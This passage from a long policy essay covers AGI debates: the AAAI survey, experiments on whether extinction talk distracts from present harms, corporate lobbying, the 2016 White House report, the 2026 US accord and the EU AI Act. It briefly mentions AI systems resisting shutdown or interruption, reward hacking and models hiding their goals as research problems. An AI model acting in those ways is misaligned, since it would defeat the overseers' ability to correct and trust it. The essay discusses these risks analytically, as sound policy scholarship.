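Researchers outside the leading companies seem to have similar doubts. AAAI surveyed its community for a March 2025 report. Of those who answered its questions about AGI, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Asked about priorities, 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly.

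These figures come from a community survey, not from the panel of 24 researchers who wrote the report. Gizmodo confused the two when it attributed the conclusions to a panel of hundreds. According to AAAI, 475 people responded. About 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research laboratory, so the people building the largest models were a small minority at most. About a fifth of all respondents were students, and just over half were in North America.

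The percentages on AGI may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If 31% had also chosen AGI, there would have been about 147 answers, and random error alone could have moved the 76% by about seven points either way. The larger uncertainty is who chose to answer, since people with strong views about AGI, for or against, had more reason to pick that topic.

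Some of the scepticism about scaling reflected a belief in older methods. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority of AAAI members thought neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence. Many expected symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to explicit facts, would have to play a large part. About 62% of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic.

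Results since then are a reason to be less confident in these answers, although they don't refute them. METR's time horizon has more than quadrupled, and Astra has learned most of the games in ARC-AGI-3. Neural networks achieved this with at least some methods that were already in use when AAAI ran its survey. Its report discusses "large reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem before answering. But developers have published too little about their newest models for outsiders to separate the effects of scale from those of new ideas. People also still dispute whether any system is AGI. A respondent who said in early 2025 that scaling was unlikely to produce AGI could say the same today, but would have to explain why scaling had got so much further than many sceptics expected.

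The question about priorities is harder to interpret because hardly anyone would argue for an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits, and someone who wants to build AGI can also want a good balance. The answers show that most respondents did not regard AGI as an end in itself, but they don't show that those respondents wanted others to stop pursuing it. The incidents of 2026 make the majority's priority look sensible, since OpenAI had to interrupt training to fix security weaknesses it could have looked for earlier.

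The 23% may be the most interesting figure for premise 5. After fifteen years of talk about AGI, fewer than a quarter of these mostly academic researchers put direct pursuit of it first. The talk seems to have changed where the money goes more than what university researchers want. Money can still influence them, though. AAAI observes that more and more researchers work for companies, where the hardware they need is easier to get, and that this raises questions about how universities can keep students and recruit staff. One respondent complained that graduating students "do exactly the opposite of what the world needs right now".

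### The near-term and long-term camps

Talk of general AI has also divided the people who study AI's effects on society. In 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, described a dispute between "presentists", who wanted to focus on existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who wanted to focus on AI that might transform the world. Some presentists called the futurists' concerns a distraction, and some futurists thought the problems they worked on were far more important than everyone else's.

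The field's history helps explain the division. According to AAAI, AI researchers had learned from years of broken promises to avoid speculating about the future, so philosophers such as Bostrom took over that role. One exception was a study of AI's possible long-term influence on society, which AAAI's president commissioned in 2008. But researchers who studied unfair algorithms found more support in universities and built up their own conferences. The two groups still cooperated at times, for instance in opposing autonomous weapons.

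In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) argue that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" make the disagreement worse because people use them inconsistently. For example, one writer they cite defines near-term issues by when they arise but long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the split with four dimensions, each a matter of degree.

- Capabilities: whether the research concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
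- Impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether the issue is well understood or speculative.
- Extremity: whether the research gives priority to effects on an especially large scale.

One question they think researchers have neglected is whether injustices from today's algorithms could have irreversible effects on inequality. A more specific version is whether software that already screens job applicants could lock in existing inequalities for generations. It can be placed on the four dimensions as follows.

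| Dimension | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current | Employers can already use such software |
| Impacts | Decades ahead | A rejected applicant may earn less for life and have less to pass on to children |
| Certainty | Mixed | Researchers can test the software for bias now, but its effect on the next generation is speculative |
| Extremity | Potentially high | A few programs could screen applicants across a whole economy |

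This question involves near-term capabilities but long-term impacts. A research group that studies only advanced AI may ignore it because the software is ordinary, while a group that studies only present harms may consider only the applicants who have already lost out. If funders divide their money between these two kinds of group, nobody may study the effect on the next generation.

The labels can also make people argue about the wrong thing. In 2016 Etzioni replied to Bostrom by using a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. Etzioni was defending premise 2 of the case for waiting, when the dispute was largely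 about premise 4.

The four dimensions don't remove every disagreement. They overlap, because studying the most extreme effects usually means accepting more speculation. They also leave out moral differences, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim to help than future people. Prunkl and Whittlestone therefore ask researchers to state these beliefs too. Many researchers seem willing to work across the divide. In the AAAI survey, about 56% of those who answered the ethics questions wanted the two communities to coordinate more, and an association for both safety and ethics drew 700 people to its first conference in February 2025.

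Progress in AI has also weakened the division, because a question can move along the dimensions while researchers are still working on it. In 2015, the question of whether an AI system would resist being switched off was speculative and concerned machines that nobody had built. Ten years later, researchers were testing it on commercial models.

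## Does talk of general AI crowd out present harms?

Researchers on near-term and long-term AI disagree partly about where attention should go. Critics say talk of general AI uses up concern, money and political effort that people harmed by today's systems need. This is the part of premise 5 that the public hears most often. Some of it can be checked against data, unlike most of the case for waiting.

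### What the critics claim

Etzioni made this claim in 2020, in the article that proposed his four canaries. He wrote that "AI eschatology" without such warning signs distracts from existing issues, such as discrimination in criminal sentencing and credit scoring, and AI's effect on employment. The claim became much more common in 2023. On 30 May that year, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and many leading researchers signed it.

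In June, the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and suggested that such talk draws attention away from the real issues like a magician's sleight of hand (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a related attack. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they argue that the movement to build AGI harms marginalised groups, centralises power, and uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols.

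"Distraction" could mean at least three things here.

1. People who hear about extinction worry less about bias, misinformation and job losses.
2. Funders give less to groups working on those harms than they otherwise would.
3. Legislators spend less time on those harms, and so pass fewer or weaker laws against them.

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, made the second and third claims together in October 2023. She said that putting hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

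All three concern talk of extinction, which is only part of the discussion about general AI. Someone who asks what chatbots will do to clerical jobs is discussing both general-purpose AI and a present harm.

### The headline experiments

The best evidence on the first claim comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited participants through the survey site Prolific, and nobody took part twice. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

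One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. The table shows how ratings differed between people who had read the existential headlines and the control group.

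| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
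| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of that many tests would be expected to fall below 0.05 by luck alone.

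Six of the seven differences for immediate risks are positive, whereas they should be negative if the distraction claim were true of the public. Only one of those six is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh is the rating of impact in the second experiment, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale and missed the threshold for statistical significance by a thousandth. Hoes and Gilardi call the results on impact mixed, which is fair. The third experiment's unadjusted p-value suggests a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which makes a fall as large as the second experiment's unlikely. But a simple average of the two results is still a drop of about 0.15 points, and a small effect of that size remains possible.

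In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, describes this as much greater worry about present risks, but it would be more exact to say that participants considered extinction less probable and about as serious.

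The design suits a claim about individual opinion, but it leaves out how institutions choose which problems to address. The questionnaire prompted every participant to consider immediate harms. A newsroom, however, may run a story about extinction in place of one about a biased hiring program, and its readers then get no such prompt. Legislators also have limited time for hearings, and foundations have limited money for grants. Participants read five headlines once, so the study also can't show the effect of seeing similar headlines for three years.

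*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It contrasts the experiments with the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

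The risk of extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for communications and policy organisations, tested messages on the public and conclude that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They found that concern rises more when the subject is lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. This is reassuring about voters, but ministers can still spend time on a message that fails with the public.

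### Money and search interest

Testing the second claim requires records of what funders did. The fullest attempt to collect them is an analysis posted on a forum for effective altruists in late 2023. Its author works in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to those who focus on current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical paper, uses this analysis as its main empirical source, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence. One of the paper's authors is at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training.

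The grants in the analysis went up. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Another large donor, the MacArthur Foundation, raised its grant to AI for the People, a smaller group, from $100,000 a year to $175,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms, but they didn't say over how many years.

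These figures make a collapse in funding implausible, at least for that period, but they don't show that talk of extinction had no effect. Two funders and three recipients are a small sample, foundations often plan grants many months ahead, and ChatGPT had made it easier to raise money for every kind of AI work. The grants might have grown either more or less without the extinction statement. The figures also stop in 2023, long before the largest sums went into AI.

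The same analysis used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, after controlling for interest in AI generally. It found no effect distinguishable from zero for ten of them. For each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI hype, rose by 0.4. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1.

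The two clear gains were for a person and an organisation, and the two clear losses were for subjects. This gives the critics a little support, because a public argument can make the people in it famous without spreading interest in what they are arguing about. But there are only four results, and the author admitted that the model surely left out other influences. Searches for "AI ethics" were also higher after the spring of 2023 than before it.

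### Legislative time

President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 suggests that concern about extinction had not taken over policy that year. The order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as the dangers of very capable models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. Introducing a bill takes far less effort than passing one, so these bills are better evidence of interest than of results.

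Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers explained that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. That division of labour is sensible if those bodies do the work, but the summit itself still gave present harms less time.

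*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer threats such as cyber attacks and child abuse material. The Lords committee added that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out and noted the lack of early-warning indicators. The article argues that both sides of this debate give too little weight to the global South, where misinformation had already done damage in countries such as Kenya before chatbots existed.

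In California, present harms took priority over catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his stated reasons was that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

Some critics have changed their minds. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, helped write *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an early reply to the extinction statement. When Hoes and Gilardi's results came out in April 2025, he said he had thought for more than a year that he had been wrong about distraction. He also thought the claim was wrong about advocacy groups, because safety and ethics groups had often benefited from each other's efforts despite their reluctance to cooperate. Some safety advocates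 now make the reverse complaint, that disputes over bias have made the word "safety" toxic to American politicians.

### When do two concerns compete?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the philosophical version of the distraction argument in two steps. The first is that talk about existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing laws for future systems. The second is that if these effects occur, the talk distracts from present harms.

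They respond to the first step by arguing that other causes explain these effects better, since ChatGPT attracted the investment and executives were already powerful. They go too far in saying there is no evidence that talk of existential risk increases investment, since Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find an early investor. But that single case is weak evidence about why investors have put in billions since 2022.

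The second step is weaker, because the two concerns need not draw on a fixed supply of attention. Let A be the total attention people give to AI's dangers and s the share that goes to future systems. Present harms then receive

A × (1 − s)

Suppose warnings about extinction raise the share of AI attention that goes to general AI from 10% to 30%, and the rest goes to present harms. If total attention to AI stays the same, attention to present harms falls by 22%, from 90% of the total to 70%. If the warnings also make people take AI more seriously, total attention grows, and present harms get more attention than before once that growth exceeds about 29% (0.9 ÷ 0.7 = 1.29). Interest in AI grew by much more than that after 2022, but ChatGPT caused most of the growth. Only the part due to the warnings counts here, and nobody has measured it.

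Whether talk of general AI crowds out present harms depends on the institution. Time is limited at a summit with four roundtables, or for a developer's safety team with one month before a release. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some such trade-off exists. A team worried about bias might spend the month removing toxic and prejudiced text from the training data, while a team worried about loss of control might consider that work useless. A broad instrument such as Biden's executive order has no such limit, since a frightened government can add a section on new risks without removing an existing one.

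A single measure can sometimes address both present harms and the risks of general AI. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), an essay in Time, argues that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. For example, a law could require developers to let independent testers examine a model before release. The testers could use the same access, staff and power to delay a release to check whether the model ranks job applicants unfairly and whether it helps people break into computers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and describes ways existing AI could worsen other threats to humanity's survival, so that some present harms are part of the long-term problem.

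Not every measure addresses both present harms and possible future harms from general AI. A filter that blocks racist answers doesn't protect against a system that hides its goals, and a plan for shutting down a dangerous model doesn't help someone whom a credit-scoring program has wrongly refused a loan.

When resources are fixed, people have to decide which concern deserves more of them. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argues that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important, and that war and climate change were plainly more urgent in 2023. Price, a philosopher, replies with a rule he calls "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk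 for a technology that could kill everyone.

Price's rule shows that the danger deserves some attention, but not how much. A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, which present harms could well outweigh if we leave out future generations. A one-in-a-hundred chance amounts to 80 million. Most of the argument about distraction is about which of these probabilities is closer to the truth. Price wants a single community to work on both kinds of risk, since regulators will have to deal with both.

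### What companies have lobbied for

Some critics worry less about attention being limited than about who directs it. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a press release about a paper by academic ethicists, accuses industry leaders of monopolising the global discussion of AI. Schneier on Security (2023) counts people motivated by business revenue among the factions in the debate, and complains that coded language makes it hard to tell what anyone wants. *Nature*'s editors wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

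Lobbying is a better test of this than speeches, and OpenAI's record in 2023 supports the critics. In May its leaders called for an international authority to oversee superintelligence, but they also wrote that companies should be free to build models below a high threshold of capability without licences or audits. A month later, Time published a 2022 document in which OpenAI told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. So OpenAI asked for strict rules on machines that did not exist and light ones on the products it was selling. Its leaders may sincerely have thought that the danger lay in future systems, but this position also suited the company's commercial interests.

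OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's bill on catastrophic risk, which Newsom vetoed. Their opposition is harder for the critics to explain, because companies that talked about disaster in order to steer legislators towards rules for the future should have welcomed the bill. Anthropic, after obtaining amendments, said only that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In 2025 Marc Andreessen's investment firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a political fund of more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. One of the fund's first targets was a sponsor of New York's bill on the dangers of frontier models.

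Companies have also used the distraction claim. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculative and "sometimes somewhat futuristic predictions" should not crowd out nearer challenges. Meta could use that argument to oppose a law about future systems, just as OpenAI could argue in Brussels that the real danger lay ahead. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening the public would be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation, because frightened legislators tend to regulate more. They also cite the chief executive of Google, who called the biased output of its image generator unacceptable, but this is less convincing because it shows only that companies respond to a scandal after it happens.

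The surviving version of the corporate argument is therefore more about binding rules than about the future. A company gains from talk of distant dangers as long as the talk leads to promises it can interpret for itself, but tends to resist when the talk leads to a law. The voluntary accord that Trump and the developers signed in September 2026 fits this pattern. Amodei's request two months later for a law imposing a waiting period on every leading developer fits less easily, because Anthropic would have to obey it too. But its competitors would also have to wait, so the request is still compatible with self-interest.

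## When governments took up general-purpose AI

Legislators have to decide when to write a law on AI. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, explained why this timing is hard. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, jobs, factories and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

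The case for waiting rests on only the first half of this Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge advised governments to choose measures they could easily correct as they learned more, rather than wait or rely on better forecasts.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why that helps. Let H be the harm that a measure would prevent if a feared danger is real, and let C be what the measure costs before lawmakers can drop it. The measure is worth adopting if the probability p of the danger is high enough that

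p × H > C

Suppose H is £1 billion and the measure costs £10 million a year. If lawmakers have to renew it after two years, C is £20 million, and the measure is justified if the chance of the danger is above 2%. If nobody can get it repealed for thirty years, C is £300 million, and the chance has to be above 30%. A government can therefore act on much weaker evidence when it can reverse the measure.

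### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies similar reasoning to general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts wrote it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI gains abilities quickly while evidence about its risks comes slowly. One Giant Leap's newsletter article about the report, *The AI evidence dilemma*, explains that governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but that acting without enough of it also has risks.

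Waiting is less certain to bring knowledge about AI than Collingridge assumed, because a developer may have replaced a model by the time researchers publish a careful study of it. No one can say how fast the models will change. According to the law firm Wiggin, the report says progress before 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Rules can become entrenched too, since companies that have paid to comply with a bad rule may not want to pay again to comply with a better one.

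In biology, the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma can come very early. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank analysis with the same title as the report, says that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open-source. Once people have downloaded an open-source tool, its makers can't recall it, so the time for easy control ends on the day of publication. Of 375 tools surveyed, only 3% had any safeguards. The large developers were more careful in 2025. When their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, they strengthened the safeguards before release rather than waiting for proof of harm.

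### What the White House decided in 2016

President Obama's administration considered general AI three months before it left office. Its National Science and Technology Council concluded in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that long-term worries about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy."

Two of the council's reasons match premises 1 and 2 of the case for waiting. It saw a "broad chasm" between narrow AI and general AI, and wrote that decades of attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow solutions had made little headway. It also agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. The cover letter called human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within twenty years (before late 2036).

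The report's own evidence did not justify that much confidence. Expert estimates cited in a footnote ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and a later chapter cited a survey in which half the researchers gave general AI at least even odds by 2040. If the chance is the same every year, even odds within 24 years imply a chance of about 44% within 20 years (1 − 0.5^(20/24)), which few people would call very unlikely.

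The council's better argument, which did not depend on a date, was that the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not the fears were justified. Officials who deal with today's security, privacy and safety problems gain the skills to deal with larger ones, and the government could meanwhile pay for research on more distant AI abilities.

Obama added premise 3 in a *Wired* interview quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). He thought it prudent to choose benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". He said that if it took three or five decades, later generations could "see it coming and figure it out".

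The council had asked researchers what such benchmarks might be. Some suggested success at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that does all routine housework as well as a person. Others suggested a single method that could handle jobs that had previously needed several. The most common technical suggestion was transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new problems. In 2020, GPT-3 arguably met the second benchmark and went some way towards transfer learning, since one model could translate, summarise and answer questions from a few examples in a prompt. No robot can yet do all routine housework as well as a person. Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first US federal reporting rules for the largest models, more than three years after GPT-3.

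The report drew some unexpected reactions. MIRI, which worried more about general AI than almost anyone, called it "very promising" because the council recommended long-term research. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to comparing AI's promise to advances in mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life on Earth was a closer comparison, and suspected that officials knew this but did not want to alarm the public.

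Any harm from the 2016 judgement is hard to assess, but the council probably lost nothing on regulation by waiting. A general AI law written that year would probably have been a poor one, because nobody knew that the first widely used general-purpose systems would be language models. The report's influence was also brief, since a new president took office in January 2017 and set his own policy.

Preparation is different. The council had received 161 public comments, and several of those that MIRI collected proposed work that could start at once. Nick Bostrom's institute listed four "shovel ready" research topics:

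- supervising a learning system when feedback is scarce
- stopping a system from resisting interruption
- preventing reward hacking
- teaching a system what people want without relying on their direct feedback

Ian Goodfellow, then at OpenAI, suggested public funding so that researchers could deal with such problems early. The AAAI told the council that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it still called research on safer and more robust AI urgent.

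When the US government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the staff had to develop tests for models that millions of people already used. The claim that near-term policy would be the same either way had been roughly true of laws, but less true of things that take years to build, such as measurement methods and a staff who know how to use them. Some of the time for building these was lost, though no one can show that a more worried report would have persuaded Congress to fund more of this work.

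### The United States in 2026

In December 2025 Congress passed a law requiring the Defense Department to study AGI. The requirement is part of the annual defence policy law for fiscal 2026, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) identifies as Public Law 119-60. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), told the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee for this work by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and its members include the second-in-command of each armed service.

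The committee has to write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". It must also forecast how AI could develop "across multiple time horizons", study whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and work out how people could override such systems. The deputy secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part of the report. The whole section expires at the end of 2027, which makes it the kind of measure that Collingridge favoured.

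This is a large change from 2016, when the expectation that AGI was "at least decades" away was a reason for it to have little influence on policy. The committee has to prepare for several possible dates without choosing one. But its remit is military, and the section does not define AGI, so officers who understand the term differently may struggle to agree on whether a system is approaching it. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, who analysed the law for the research group LawAI, count nearly two dozen provisions on AI and note that many aim to speed up its adoption.

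For civilian AI, the government relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

The accord describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and tries to stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure problems are fixed. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor and does not specify how to test anything.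 Two companies could therefore both keep their promise while meeting very different standards.

The accord could still acquire some legal force. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If a model causes damage, a court might ask why its developer had no outside audit when six of its largest competitors had promised one.

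On the day of the signing, Trump also issued Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term has the same legal meaning as the old one, covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set. Official documents can therefore use it even for an email filter. In 2016, by contrast, the White House distinguished narrow AI from general AI. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

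The order could have practical effects later, because it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. Only Congress can adopt such a definition, and a broader or narrower one would change which products existing laws cover. In late November Trump said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a cost-benefit analysis and could face a free-speech challenge.

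Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The reason for not regulating had changed in ten years. The Obama administration thought general AI was too far off, while the Trump administration talks as if superintelligence has arrived and still objects to binding rules. This suggests that a belief in early AGI may not be enough to produce legislation.

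Some members of Congress want the opposite. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, describes companion bills introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bills, which are still in committee, would pause the development of systems trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations until a federal review process exists, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violations. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari then called for a pause, a cabinet-level AI department and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Voters also passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres, but Landes cautions that they were mostly worried about electricity bills and noise, so the votes are a poor guide to what they think about superintelligence.

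### How general-purpose AI entered the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, ten months after OpenAI released GPT-3 to selected customers. The proposal sorted AI by its "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed strict requirements on a list of high-risk ones, such as choosing whom to hire. It placed few or no requirements on most other uses.

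A model without a fixed use fits poorly into this scheme. Suppose that in 2021 a company with ten employees adapts GPT-3 to rank job applicants. Hiring is on the high-risk list, so the company must examine the training data for bias, document how the system was built and show that it is accurate. But only OpenAI has the data, and OpenAI has sold a text generator with no particular purpose. The duties therefore fall on the company least able to carry them out. The proposal did ask suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate with the companies that used them, but only in a recital, which creates no legal duty.

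The EU's two legislative bodies, the Council of member governments and the elected Parliament, changed this over the next three years.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Draft by Slovenia, then chairing the Council | Exempt until somebody gives it a regulated use |
| December 2022 | Council position | High-risk requirements, in adapted form, if it could serve a high-risk use |
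| June 2023 | Parliament position | Duties on the developers of "foundation models", whatever the use |
| August 2024 | Final Act in force | Duties on all general-purpose models, and more on the most capable |

The Slovenian draft confirmed the arrangement that would have hurt the ten-person company. France, which chaired the Council next, moved some responsibility back to the developers, and the Council's final version kept that change. Governments adopted this version on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but officials had finished the text in November. The text left the details to the Commission, which would have up to 18 months after the law took effect to adapt the requirements. A developer could also avoid the requirements by stating in good faith that it excluded all high-risk uses.

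Parliament wrote its position after ChatGPT's release and went further. Its text would have required developers of foundation models (broadly trained models that others can adapt) to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. They would also have had to register their models and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators settled the dispute in December, after three days of talks, by dividing the models into two tiers.

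Developers of general-purpose models now have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties unless their model is in the higher tier. The ten-person company can therefore get information about the model it builds on, which the 2021 proposal did not guarantee.

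The higher tier covers models with "systemic risk". Their developers must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Researchers commonly estimate that number with the formula

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

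where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations and stays below the line. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters and a slightly larger body of text, needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ and is above it. A developer can argue that its model is less dangerous than the number suggests, and the Commission can add models that fall below the line or change the line itself.

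These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order developers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Too late, in time or too hasty?

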